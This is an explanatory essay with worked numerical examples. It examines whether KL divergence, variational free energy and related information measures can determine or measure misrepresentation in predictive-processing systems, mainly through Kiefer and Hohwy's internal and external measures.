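# Can KL divergence and other information measures fix what a predictive system represents?

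## What is a predictive system, and what is representational content?

A state or signal has representational content if it is about something and can be right or wrong about it. The belief that spring is coming has content, and so does a road map. Many cognitive scientists hold that patterns of brain activity have content too. Philosophers have long asked what could give it to them, since neural firing doesn't look like a season or a road. Part of that discussion now concerns predictive systems, which generate expectations about their input and change to reduce the error in those expectations. Some artificial neural networks do this, and predictive processing is the theory that brains do too.

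The mathematics of such systems includes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017) think that predictive brains represent the world, and in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* they proposed KL divergence as a measure of how far such a system misrepresents. Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018) replied in *Enactivism and predictive processing* that KL divergence is covariance in another form and that facts about covariance do not entail facts about content. They write as enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's interactions with its surroundings rather than through inner representations.

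### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

A driver who sees the needle of a car's fuel gauge at the half mark learns that the tank is half full. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, and the content is that the tank is half full. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, explains content in terms of a satisfaction condition, the condition under which a representation is accurate. She adds that a representation has its effects only through its vehicle. The driver's eye responds to the angle of the needle and would respond the same way if the reading were false.

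Now suppose the needle sticks at half and the driver carries on until the tank is empty. The vehicle (the needle at half) and its content are the same as before, but the reading is now false because the tank has changed. This is misrepresentation. A state can be in error only if it has content. A gauge that has lost its needle is just as useless to the driver, but it doesn't give a false reading because it gives no reading at all. A scratch in the glass isn't wrong about the fuel either, even if it happens to lie at the same angle as the needle.

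The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the representation is aimed at on that occasion. The content is *cat*, and the perception is an error because its content doesn't match its target. The paper caused the perception, so a state's content cannot simply be whatever caused the state on that occasion.

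A better first guess is that a state's content depends on what the state *usually* occurs with. The needle of a working fuel gauge moves with the fuel level. Philosophers call any reliable statistical dependence between a signal and a condition covariation. Dretske (1983) made the idea strict in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal carries the information that the tank has fuel if the probability of fuel is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. The dependence has to be lawful, so two telephones that always ring together by coincidence carry no information about each other's callers.

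Information in this sense cannot be false. A signal carries the information that the tank is half full only if the tank is half full. The stuck gauge, whose needle always points to half, therefore no longer carries any information about the fuel level on Dretske's definition, yet the driver is right to complain that it gives a false reading. So its content is not the information it carries now. To allow for error in beliefs, Dretske identified their content with the kind of information that a structure acquired the role of carrying during learning, which it may later fail to carry. He also noted that one signal carries many pieces of information at once. For example, a working needle carries information about the fuel, the float in the tank and the current in the wire.

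People built the gauge to show fuel and read it as showing fuel, so its content derives from their intentions. Brain states cannot all get their content this way, because the intentions would need content of their own, which would also have to be explained. Philosophers of mental content therefore look for content that does not derive from other content.

### Whether a state has content, and which content it has

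Someone restoring an old car finds a small dial with its lettering worn away. The restorer may be able to tell from the wires at the back that the dial is an instrument and not an ornament, but not whether it shows fuel or oil pressure. Being unable to work out which quantity it shows does not mean that it is an ornament.

Philosophers ask two questions about internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them separately, as the question of representational status (what makes something a representation at all) and the question of content determination (what makes it a representation of cats, say, rather than dogs). Egan makes nearly the same distinction between what it takes for a structure to function as a representation and how it gets its meaning.

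The two questions are still connected. If nothing settled whether the dial shows fuel or oil pressure, nobody could call any of its readings false, since the same reading might be false of one and true of the other. Egan makes the general point that if a theory of content cannot assign a state a determinate satisfaction condition, we cannot use it to tell when the state misrepresents. Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. So a long failure to answer the second question is some evidence for a negative answer to the first, though far from proof.

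The debate over KL divergence often conflates whether a signal has content with what determines that content. Suppose Kirchhoff and Robertson are right that no fact about covariance settles what a signal is about. Then either something else settles it, or the signal has no content. Kirchhoff and Robertson favour the second, non-representational conclusion, but the premise about covariance does not by itself support it over the first. Kiefer and Hohwy instead trace content to the role a state plays inside a model whose structure resembles that of the environment. On their view, covariation is a predictable effect of representing things well, and so a clue to what a state represents, but it is no part of what makes the state a representation.

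### How a predictive system works

The input that reaches a sense organ depends on things outside the organism, which researchers call hidden causes because the system has access to them only through their effects. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, writes the relation as

s = g(c) + ω

where s is the sensory signal, c the hidden causes, g the way in which the causes produce the signal, and ω noise. A system that has an estimate of c and an estimate of g can calculate what signal to expect. When the actual signal arrives, the system subtracts the expected one from it, and uses the difference to improve its estimates.

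Consider a system that estimates how far away a barking dog is. It starts with a hypothesis about the cause of the sound, a dog about 10 metres off, and this gives it a prediction, m = 10. The next bark sounds like one from 14 metres, so the input is e = 14. The prediction error is e − m = 4. What should the new estimate be? The system could ignore the error and stay at 10, or accept all of it and move to 14. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells a reasoner how to revise a hypothesis on new evidence, gives a value in between, and the exact value depends on precision. Precision is the inverse of variance: the less a quantity scatters, the higher its precision. With π_p for the precision of the prior expectation and π_l for the precision of the input, and assuming that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution,

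new estimate = m + [π_l / (π_p + π_l)] × (e − m)

If the two precisions are equal, the fraction is one half and the new estimate is 10 + 2 = 12 metres. If the input is three times as precise as the prior, the fraction is three quarters and the estimate moves to 13. If the prior is three times as precise as the input, the estimate moves only to 11.

The new estimate then serves as the prior for the next bark. It is more precise than the old one because it rests on more evidence. For normal distributions, its precision is the sum of the old estimate's precision and the bark's. Learning therefore slows down as evidence builds up. If a second bark also sounds like one from 14 metres, with the same precision as the first, the system corrects only a third of the remaining error and moves from 12 to about 12.7 metres.

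That works well if the dog stays put, but if the dog starts to move after the system's estimate has become very certain, the system will treat the new errors as noise. The remedy Kiefer and Hohwy describe is to model further causes that act on the first. A system that models when the owner takes the dog out can give errors more weight at those times and less when the dog is back in its pen. It can also give them less weight during rush-hour traffic, when the barks seem to shift about although the dog has not moved. Predictive processing therefore posits a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and passes up only the error it cannot account for.

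A system can also reduce error by acting. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, illustrate both ways with a person who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. The hypothesis that the figure is an intruder explains the dim input well. It also leads the person to expect a better view with the light on, and they make the input match that expectation by turning on the light. The figure turns out to be clothes on a chair. The intruder hypothesis now predicts the input badly, and a new one replaces it.

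The arithmetic of the update does not fully determine what the system represents. Wiese points out that the formula has terms for means, variances and samples but none for the probability of anything, so a system can carry out this kind of Bayesian inference without any state that stands for a probability. The formula isn't specific to dogs either, since the same step from 10 to 12 could apply to a temperature in degrees. Wiese borrows Egan's example of a cash register that goes into a state for 1, then another state for 1, then a state for 2. Those numbers may be the prices of an apple and a pear and their total on one occasion, and the prices of something else on another. Egan calls the numbers *mathematical content* and the prices *cognitive content*. The dispute over KL divergence concerns cognitive content.

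### The dog in its pen

Distances can take any value, but many hypotheses concern only two possibilities. In Kiefer and Hohwy's running example, the dog is either in its pen or out for a walk, and the evidence is what the system hears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog is in its pen nine times out of ten, and that the system hears a faint bark, which is three times as likely when the dog is out as when it is in.

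| Hypothesis h | Prior p(h) | Likelihood p(e\|h) | Product p(h,e) | Posterior p(h\|e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the pen | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Out for a walk | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the sound, and the likelihood is the probability of the sound if the hypothesis is true. Their product, p(h,e), is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the sound occurs. The full set of these products, for every hypothesis and every possible sound, is a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce input. Dividing each product for this sound by their sum, 0.24, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the sound. The faint bark has raised the probability of a walk from 0.1 to 0.25, but the pen is still three times as likely.

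The sum is easy to compute with two hypotheses, but it often becomes too hard when many causes interact, and a brain would have to manage without it. According to predictive processing, the brain instead uses a recognition distribution, q(h), which assigns probabilities to the same hypotheses. The system adjusts q to bring it close to the posterior by reducing prediction error. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, describe q as the organism's "best guess" about what is causing its sensations. The guess can be poor. If q gives 0.7 to the walk and 0.3 to the pen, the system's leading hypothesis is that the dog is out, even though its own generative model makes the pen more likely. KL divergence measures the gap between q and the posterior, but neither distribution contains the fact of where the dog actually is.

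Kiefer and Hohwy distinguish two ways a prediction can be in error. It may fail to account for the signal at the level below, or it may fail to match the world. They hold that both are errors in the full sense only if the states involved have content, just as one person can contradict another only if both have said something.

The cognitive scientists Anderson and Chemero objected in 2013 that predictive processing conflates two senses of "prediction". One is a forecast that has content, such as a person's forecast of tomorrow's weather. The other is merely that activity in one group of neurons anticipates activity in another. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that a neural prediction fits both descriptions. Its vehicle is a signal that travels down the hierarchy and is compared with the activity there, and its content comes from its place in the whole network. Ramstead and colleagues accept the same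 mathematics but reject that reading of it, at least for active inference, a related theory that centres on the choice of actions. They treat its generative model as a means of controlling behaviour, and deny that the model represents the environment by resembling it.

All sides can therefore accept the equations, in which the two hypotheses are only h₁ and h₂. The person who drew up the table supplied the words "pen" and "walk", and anyone who thinks the system itself represents a dog has to explain what about the system makes those the right words.

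## What does KL divergence measure?

KL divergence is calculated using only the probabilities in two distributions over the same outcomes, so the words "pen" and "walk" play no part in the calculation. The easiest way to see what it measures is through message coding.

A weather station in a valley sends one report a day. Half of its days are sunny, a quarter are rainy, an eighth are foggy and an eighth are snowy. To keep the reports short, the operator gives the commonest weather the shortest signal: 0 for sun, 10 for rain, 110 for fog and 111 for snow. A report then takes 1.75 binary digits, or bits, on average, and no other unambiguous code does better. For these frequencies that minimum equals the entropy of the valley's weather. For a distribution p over outcomes i, entropy is

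H(p) = Σ p(i) log [1/p(i)]

The surprisal of an outcome i is log [1/p(i)], so rarer outcomes have higher surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, snow in the valley has a surprisal of 3 bits, which is also the length of its signal. Entropy is the average surprisal and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Now a station on a nearby mountain borrows the valley's code. Half of the mountain's days are snowy, a quarter are foggy, and sun and rain have an eighth each. Its reports take 2.625 bits on average, although a code designed for mountain weather would need only 1.75. The difference, 0.875 bits a day, is the KL divergence between the two distributions, with the mountain's as p and the valley's as q:

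KL(p||q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the mathematician Tom Leinster explains KL divergence as the average extra length of messages when their code is designed for the wrong set of frequencies. Work on inference mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### The dog example in full

The same formula can compare a system's estimate of where a dog is with the posterior under its generative model. In this version of the earlier example, the dog goes out more often, so the prior is 0.7 for the pen and 0.3 for a walk. The likelihoods of the faint bark are unchanged. The last column gives the system's estimate, q.

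| Hypothesis h | Prior p(h) | Likelihood p(e\|h) | Product p(h,e) | Posterior p(h\|e) | Estimate q(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the pen | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.4375 | 0.2 |
| Out for a walk | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.5625 | 0.8 |

The two products add up to 0.32, which is p(e), the probability of hearing such a bark at all. Both the posterior and q favour the walk, but q is much more confident of it. The divergence of q from the posterior is

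0.2 × log (0.2/0.4375) + 0.8 × log (0.8/0.5625) = −0.157 + 0.282 = 0.125 nats

The term for the pen is negative because q gives the pen less probability than the posterior does. The total still cannot be negative. Both distributions add up to 1, so if q is too low on one hypothesis it must be too high on another, and the formula weights each term by q, which counts the overestimates more heavily. The proof takes one line. For any positive number x, log x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Therefore

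−KL(p||q) = Σ p(i) log [q(i)/p(i)] ≤ Σ p(i) [q(i)/p(i) − 1] = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) = 0

where the last step assumes that p gives every outcome some probability. (Outcomes with p(i) = 0 drop out of the sums and can only make the result lower.) The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In terms of the weather stations, no code can beat the one designed for a station's own weather.

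The order of the two distributions matters. In the dog example, putting the posterior first gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.125, because the log ratios are now weighted by the posterior instead of q. If q gave the walk probability 1 and the pen probability 0, KL(q||posterior) would be only 0.575 nats, but KL(posterior||q) would be infinite, because the posterior gives the pen a nonzero probability.

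The order of the two distributions affects which estimate a system reaches when it cannot match the posterior exactly. Suppose the barks point to two likely places for the dog, the pen at 10 metres and the gate at 30, but q has to be a single bell curve. Minimising the divergence with q first concentrates q on one of the two peaks, so the system would be confident of either the pen or the gate. Minimising it with q second spreads q over both places and the lawn between them, where the dog hardly ever is. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) illustrates this general pattern.

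Besides being asymmetric, KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than one through a third point, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *Entropy and Diversity* gives three distributions for which the direct divergence is 1.757 nats, but the two divergences through the intermediate distribution add up to only 1.190 nats.

Relabelling the outcomes in both distributions, however, makes no difference. If the labels "walk" and "pen" in the table were swapped and the numbers left in place, the sum would have the same two terms and still come to 0.125. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, proved that this symmetry is one of four properties that together determine KL divergence up to a constant factor. The others are that it is zero for identical distributions, that it obeys a rule for adding up choices made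 in stages, and that it meets a mild condition excluding badly behaved functions. For quantities such as distance, the counterpart of relabelling is an invertible change of scale, such as switching from metres to feet. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that such a change leaves a family of divergences, including KL, unchanged.

### Reducing the divergence without computing the posterior

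Using KL divergence to improve q seems problematic, because the formula contains the posterior, which is too hard to compute. Statisticians face the same problem and solve it with variational inference, which relies on a short piece of algebra.

The posterior p(h|e) equals p(h,e)/p(e). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) = Σ q(h) log [q(h)/p(h,e)] + Σ q(h) log p(e)

In the last sum log p(e) is the same for every hypothesis, and the q(h) add up to 1, so that sum is simply log p(e). Now write L for Σ q(h) log [p(h,e)/q(h)], which is the other sum with its sign reversed. Then

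KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) + L = log p(e)

In the dog example, L is 0.2 × log (0.14/0.2) + 0.8 × log (0.18/0.8) = −1.265. Adding the divergence of 0.125 gives the logarithm of 0.32, which is −1.139, up to rounding.

The right-hand side depends on the bark and the generative model but not on q. So if q changes and L goes up, the divergence must go down by the same amount. L itself contains only q and the products p(h,e), which the system can get by multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Here is what happens as q moves:

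| q(pen) | q(walk) | L | KL divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.265 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.179 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.142 | 0.003 |
| 0.4375 | 0.5625 | −1.139 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.147 | 0.008 |

A system that tried small changes to q and kept those that raised L would reach the posterior without dividing by p(e). Along the way, L alone would not determine the size of the divergence. After the first step, the rise in L shows that the divergence has fallen by 0.085, but calculating the remaining 0.040 also requires log p(e).

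With two hypotheses, L is unnecessary because it is easier to add 0.14 and 0.18. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give an example where the sum has too many terms to compute. A statistician wants to sort n data points into K clusters, and p(e) has a term for each of the Kⁿ ways to assign points to clusters. Twenty points and three clusters already give about 3.5 billion terms. L is also an average over all the assignments, but it averages logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If q treats the unknowns as independent of one another, the statistician can therefore calculate the average piece by piece, using 60 probabilities for the cluster assignments (three for each of the twenty points).

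A q chosen for convenience may be unable to match the posterior. Whether the dog is out and whether its owner is out are closely connected, so even the best q that treats them as independent will differ from the posterior. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates how spread out the posterior is.

Neuroscientists usually work with −L, which they call variational free energy. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, develops the mathematics of the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that brains and other biological systems behave so as to minimise this quantity. Rearranging the identity gives

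free energy = KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) − log p(e)

which is the divergence plus the surprisal of the evidence. In the dog example the free energy is 1.265 nats, and a better estimate can remove only 0.125 of it. The other 1.139 can change only if the system acts to get different input or revises its generative model.

If the model changes, lower free energy no longer guarantees a smaller divergence. Suppose the system comes to expect faint barks from the pen as often as from a walk, so the likelihood for the pen rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while q stays at 0.2 and 0.8. The bark is now less surprising, and the free energy falls from 1.265 to 1.045. But the bark is also no longer evidence for a walk, so the posterior returns to the prior, 0.7 for the pen, and the divergence of q from the posterior rises from 0.125 to 0.534.

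### Squared prediction error

None of this looks much like the subtraction e − m by which a predictive system calculates its error. The connection comes from the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Take two bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and the same variance σ². At any point x, the logarithm of the ratio of their heights is

[(x − m₂)² − (x − m₁)²] / 2σ²

KL divergence is the average of this over values of x drawn from the first curve. The average of (x − m₁)² is then σ², by the definition of variance, and the average of (x − m₂)² is σ² + (m₁ − m₂)². Subtracting one from the other leaves

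KL = (m₁ − m₂)² / 2σ²

If one curve is centred on 10 metres and the other on 14, and each has a variance of 4 square metres, the divergence is 16/8 = 2 nats. If each variance is 16 square metres, the divergence is only 0.5 nats because the curves overlap more. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the divergence is half the squared error multiplied by the signal's precision.

The formula applies only when the variances are equal. Two curves with the same mean of 10 metres but variances of 1 and 4 still diverge by 0.318 nats if the narrower one comes first.

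Kiefer and Hohwy treat the minimisation of prediction error as a case of variational inference in which all the distributions are Gaussian. The update from the previous section shows how this works. The system expected the dog at 10 metres and heard a bark from 14. Give the prior and the input a variance of 1 each, and let μ be the centre of the system's new estimate. Leaving out terms that do not depend on μ, the free energy is

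½(14 − μ)² + ½(μ − 10)²

The first part is the squared error in predicting the bark, and the second is the squared distance from what the system expected beforehand. The total is 8 if the estimate stays at 10 and 5 if it moves to 11. It reaches its minimum of 4 at 12, the estimate that Bayes' rule gave. The posterior is a bell curve centred on 12 with a variance of ½. If q has the same variance, its KL divergence from the posterior is (μ − 12)², which is 4, 1 and 0 for the three estimates and so falls by the same amounts as the total. A system that only reduces this total of squared errors is therefore also reducing a KL divergence, provided that its Gaussian assumptions hold.

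### Training loss

KL divergence also turns up in the training of neural networks that output probabilities. Suppose the dog is in its pen on 70 evenings out of 100 and out on the other 30, and that a network gives the pen a probability of 0.6 every evening. A common way to score it is by the surprisal of what happened: 0.511 nats for an evening in the pen (−log 0.6) and 0.916 for an evening out (−log 0.4). The average over the 100 evenings is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

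−Σ p(i) log q(i) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

Here p is the distribution of outcomes in the data, 0.7 and 0.3, and q is the network's output, 0.6 and 0.4. The cross-entropy is 0.6325, which is an entropy of 0.6109 plus a divergence of 0.0216. Training changes q but not the data, so any reduction in the loss is an equal reduction in the divergence. The best this network can do is output 0.7 and 0.3, which still leaves a loss of 0.6109. To do better, it would need more input, such as the time of day, that helps to tell one kind of evening from the other. *Entropy and Diversity* likewise notes that a standard method in statistics, choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable, is equivalent to choosing the one with the smallest KL divergence from the data.

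This kind of training puts the two distributions in the opposite order from variational inference. The frequencies in the data come first and supply the weights, so a network has an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to something that then happens. The training compares the network's output with the outcomes in its data, whereas variational inference compares a system's estimate of hidden causes with the posterior under its own model.

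### What the definition takes as given

A KL divergence is calculated over a set of outcomes, and its value can depend on how finely that set is divided. Suppose that p gives 0.5 to the pen, 0.3 to a walk and 0.2 to the garden, while q gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.041 nats. If the only outcomes are "in the pen" and "not in the pen", both distributions give 0.5 to each, and the divergence is zero. *Model averaging approaches to data subset selection* (2023) restates Kullback and Leibler's general theorem that merging outcomes lowers the divergence if it loses information that distinguishes the two distributions, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Splitting an outcome doesn't always raise the divergence. If walks are divided into those that begin on an even minute and those that begin on an odd one, and p and q both split them half and half, the divergence stays the same.

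The calculation also needs a rule for matching the probabilities in one distribution with those in the other. In the dog example, the 0.2 in q goes with the 0.4375 in the posterior because both are probabilities that the dog is in its pen. Someone who had only the numbers, 0.2 and 0.8 for q and 0.4375 and 0.5625 for the posterior, could just as well match the 0.2 with the 0.5625. The divergence would then be 0.276 instead of 0.125, and nothing in the formula would show that the match was wrong.

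## Can KL divergence measure how far a predictive system misrepresents the world?

KL divergence compares two distributions whose outcomes someone has already matched up, so measuring misrepresentation with it requires specifying which distributions to compare. Kiefer and Hohwy discuss three candidates. They set aside a comparison between the input a system predicts and the input it gets. They instead propose an internal measure, which compares the system's estimate with its own generative model, and an external measure, which compares that model with the world.

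Kiefer and Hohwy note that a map can mislead a hiker in two ways. It may show a bridge that isn't there, or it may be accurate while the hiker is wrong about where they are on it. Similarly, a predictive system's generative model can differ in structure from its environment, or the system can have a good model and still infer something false on a particular occasion. Kiefer and Hohwy designed their measures for structural errors, but argue that the measures also indicate how often the system infers a false hypothesis.

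### Predicted input and actual input

The oldest candidate comes from Hinton and Sejnowski's *Optimal Perceptual Inference* (1983), which describes a neural network for interpreting images. Each unit in the network is either on or off. The environment sets the visible units, which play the part of a sense organ, and the network itself sets the hidden units. When nothing outside drives the visible units, the network runs freely, and they go on and off in patterns that depend only on its connections. The network has a perfect model of its environment, in Hinton and Sejnowski's sense, if every pattern turns up as often in free running as it does when the environment is in control. Their measure of the discrepancy is

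G = Σ P(V) log [P(V)/P′(V)]

where P(V) is the probability of a pattern V when the environment drives the visible units, and P′(V) is its probability in free running. This is a KL divergence with the environment's distribution first.

Suppose a system has one visible unit, which is on when there is a faint bark. The generative model in the last section gave a faint bark a probability of 0.32. If faint barks occur on half of all evenings, G is 0.069 nats, and if they occur on 32% of evenings, G is zero.

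The network can lower G without a teacher. For each connection, it compares how often the two units are on together when the environment controls the visible units and when the network runs freely, then changes the connection's weight in proportion to the difference. The network usually cannot match the environment perfectly, because twenty visible units have over a million possible patterns and, with ten hidden units, the network has only about 450 weights to model them. But if the environment has regularities and the hidden units capture them, the match can be good, and the network can then fill in the missing part of an incomplete pattern.

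Kiefer and Hohwy object that G depends only on the visible units. A model that gives the pen and the walk even chances, with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.44 for the faint bark, also gives the bark a total probability of 0.32. Its G is therefore the same, even though it makes the walk more probable after a bark (0.6875 instead of 0.5625). Kiefer and Hohwy think that in real cases two different networks of causes would almost never predict exactly the same input. But they still regard G as at best a stand-in for misrepresentation, because on their account a model misrepresents when its structure differs from that of the thing it models.

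### The estimate and the generative model

Their internal measure is KL(q(h)||p(h|e)), the divergence of the system's estimate from the posterior under its own generative model. They hold that the system misrepresents the state of the world whenever this divergence is above zero. They describe a system whose estimate favours the walk although its posterior favours the pen. With the figures from the first dog example (0.7 for the walk in q, 0.75 for the pen in the posterior), the divergence is 0.446 nats.

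Unlike G, this measure concerns hypotheses about causes. It also depends on the model's structure, because that structure is how some hypotheses and inputs make others more or less probable. In the version of predictive processing that Kiefer and Hohwy adopt, connections running up the brain's hierarchy take the system from input to causes, and connections running down take it from causes to predicted input. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the two sets of connections can be compared, although their opposite directions might seem to give them different contents. In a well-trained system, they say, one set approximately inverts the other, so the two share a structure, much as a person and their mirror image do.

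Another advantage is that the system itself can use this measure, because both distributions belong to it. The comparison is therefore available from what Kiefer and Hohwy call the "animal's perspective". The animal can't observe the divergence's value directly, but as long as its generative model stays fixed, it can lower the divergence by lowering its free energy.

The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that this error is only relative to the generative model. If the internal measure is zero, q does not misrepresent the world *as the generative model represents it*, but that model may itself be wrong, just as an exact copy of an old map keeps the original's errors.

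### The generative model and the world

Kiefer and Hohwy propose KL(p(h|e)||c(h)) as a measure of error about the world itself, where the actual causes in the environment determine the distribution c. They assume that causal relations can be understood in terms of probabilities. To compare c with the posterior after a faint bark, one has to restrict c to evenings with such a bark. It then gives the share of those evenings on which the dog is in its pen.

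Suppose that the pen lies behind a barn, which muffles the barking, and that the walks lead past the house. Faint barks then come mostly from the pen, but the system's model has it the other way round. With invented figures, 1,000 evenings look like this:

| Kind of evening | According to the model | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Faint bark, dog in the pen | 140 | 288 |
| Faint bark, dog out | 180 | 32 |
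| No faint bark, dog in the pen | 560 | 412 |
| No faint bark, dog out | 120 | 268 |

After a faint bark the model gives the pen 140/320 = 0.4375 and the walk 0.5625, as in the last section. In the world the proportions are 0.9 and 0.1. If the system infers perfectly, so that q equals the posterior, the internal measure is zero. The external measure is

0.4375 × log (0.4375/0.9) + 0.5625 × log (0.5625/0.1) = −0.316 + 0.972 = 0.656 nats

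G is also zero, because both columns have 320 evenings with faint barks. So a system can predict its input as well as possible, draw exactly the right conclusions from its model, and still be badly wrong about the dog.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose that, through some fault in its inference, the same system arrives at a q of 0.9 for the pen and 0.1 for the walk. This estimate matches the world, but its divergence from the posterior is 0.476 nats. If the system reduced that divergence, it would replace a correct estimate with an incorrect one.

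Neither measure compares q directly with the world, and neither does their sum. If q assigns 0.2 to the pen and 0.8 to the walk, the internal measure is 0.125 nats and the external one is still 0.656, for a total of 0.781. But the divergence of q from c is 1.363 nats. Because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, an estimate can be much further from the world than the sum of the two measures suggests.

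The external measure also has to be an average over many occasions. If c described a single evening when the dog was in its pen, it would assign 1 to the pen and 0 to the walk, and KL(p||c) would be infinite for every model that gave the walk any probability. Putting c first, as in Hinton and Sejnowski's measure, would give a finite result of −log 0.4375, or 0.827 nats. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that each occasion has a definite set of causes and that even a very likely hypothesis is sometimes false. They describe both of their measures as averages.

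They go on to claim that a measure of structural error also serves as a measure of how often the system selects a false hypothesis. To test this, keep the world at 0.9 and 0.1, let the system always select the hypothesis with the higher posterior, and vary its model:

| Posterior for the pen | Posterior for the walk | External measure (nats) | Selected hypothesis | Share of such evenings on which it is false |
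|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | Pen | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.311 | Pen | 10% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.489 | Pen | 10% |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.533 | Walk | 90% |
| 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.656 | Walk | 90% |

The system never does better by having a worse model, so the claim is right about the general direction. But the amount of structural error is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. The rate of false hypotheses stays at 10% as the divergence rises from 0 to 0.489, then jumps to 90% after a tiny further rise.

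### Does learning make the internal measure track the external one?

An outside observer could in principle calculate the external measure, but the system cannot, because it has access to c only through its senses. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that the internal measure is "very likely over time to track the external one". They argue that the system's prediction errors depend on input caused by the world, and so do its priors, which it builds up from earlier rounds of inference. In this sense the world supervises the learning, although nobody labels the input. On their account, as the generative model improves, the posterior gets closer to the actual distribution of causes, so an estimate that stays close to the posterior also gets closer to the truth.

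The argument requires the generative model to improve, because reducing the internal measure does not by itself reduce the external one. As q moves from probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the posterior, the internal measure falls from 0.125 to zero, but the external measure stays at 0.656 because it does not depend on q.

What, then, pushes the generative model towards the world? The last section showed that free energy is the internal divergence plus the surprisal of the input. If one averages this over all the input that the world actually provides, the surprisal splits into two parts, just as the training loss did:

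average free energy = average internal measure + G + entropy of the input

The entropy depends only on the world and the system's senses, so learning can reduce only the internal measure and G. The distribution of causes, c, does not appear in the equation. Any pressure towards the right causes has to come through G, which Kiefer and Hohwy set aside because it concerns only input. They can expect the external measure to fall only if a model that predicts its input well is also likely to have the right causes. That is what they claim when they say that different causal structures almost never predict the same input.

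In the barn example, that condition fails. The internal measure and G are both zero, so the average free energy is already at its minimum of 0.627 nats, and no change to the system's model would lower it.

That system, however, can only sense whether there is a faint bark. Suppose it can also see the pen. Its model implies that on 140 evenings in 1,000 there will be a faint bark while the dog is visible in the pen, but it gets this combination on 288. G rises from zero to 0.241 nats, and the system now has errors from which it can learn that faint barks come from the pen. Kiefer and Hohwy stress that the higher levels of a brain's hierarchy combine several senses and integrate information over time, and each additional source of input makes it harder for a wrong model to go undetected. Their claim is therefore plausible as a claim about what usually happens in animals with rich, overlapping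 senses. It guarantees nothing about a particular system, and the error on a particular evening can still be large when the internal measure is low.

### What the hypotheses have to mean beforehand

In Kiefer and Hohwy's theory, KL divergence can measure how wrong a network's hypotheses are only once those hypotheses have content, which each gets from its role in the structure of the whole network. A state is the hypothesis that a dog is present because, for example, it sends predictions of barking to lower levels and its prior probability differs between town and country. Similarly, a mechanic can find that a fuel gauge reads ten litres too high only by knowing that the gauge shows fuel and which needle position stands for which amount.

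Kirchhoff and Robertson, who object that KL divergence is really covariance, summarise the argument they oppose as offering a measure of misrepresentation "and therefore, a measure of representational content". Kiefer and Hohwy don't need that inference, and it fails for a gauge, since the number of litres by which a gauge is off doesn't measure what the gauge is about.

Still, the two measures depend on prior content, which limits what they can explain. The internal measure compares two distributions over the same states, so pairing the states is easy, but the result is 0.125 nats whether h₁ is about a dog, a sheep or nothing. We therefore can't infer from this number that the system has contents. A system without contents could have the same divergence without misrepresenting anything.

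The external measure also requires someone to supply a mapping between states of the system and places where a dog might be, because the posterior is a distribution over the states and c is a distribution over the places. If h₁ stands for the pen, the external measure after a faint bark is 0.656 nats. If h₁ stands for the walk, the same posterior is compared with 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is 0.381 nats.

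Choosing the mapping with the lowest divergence gives inconsistent results. After a faint bark, h₁ would stand for the walk. Averaged over all 1,000 evenings, however, the external measure is 0.285 nats if h₁ stands for the pen and 0.387 if it stands for the walk, so h₁ would stand for the pen. More seriously, if we always chose the interpretation with the least error, a system that is wrong about nearly everything would be reinterpreted as right about something else, but the measure was meant to allow for large errors.

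Kiefer and Hohwy provisionally suggest that the model's graph must map onto the graph of causes in a way that preserves the connections (a homomorphism), and that the divergence then gives the degree of mismatch. In the dog example, the graph is a single arrow from the dog's whereabouts to the bark. Many other pairs of things have the same structure, such as rain and a wet street. A larger network fits fewer things, so the suggestion is more helpful for more complex models, but then the structure, rather than the divergence, selects the contents.

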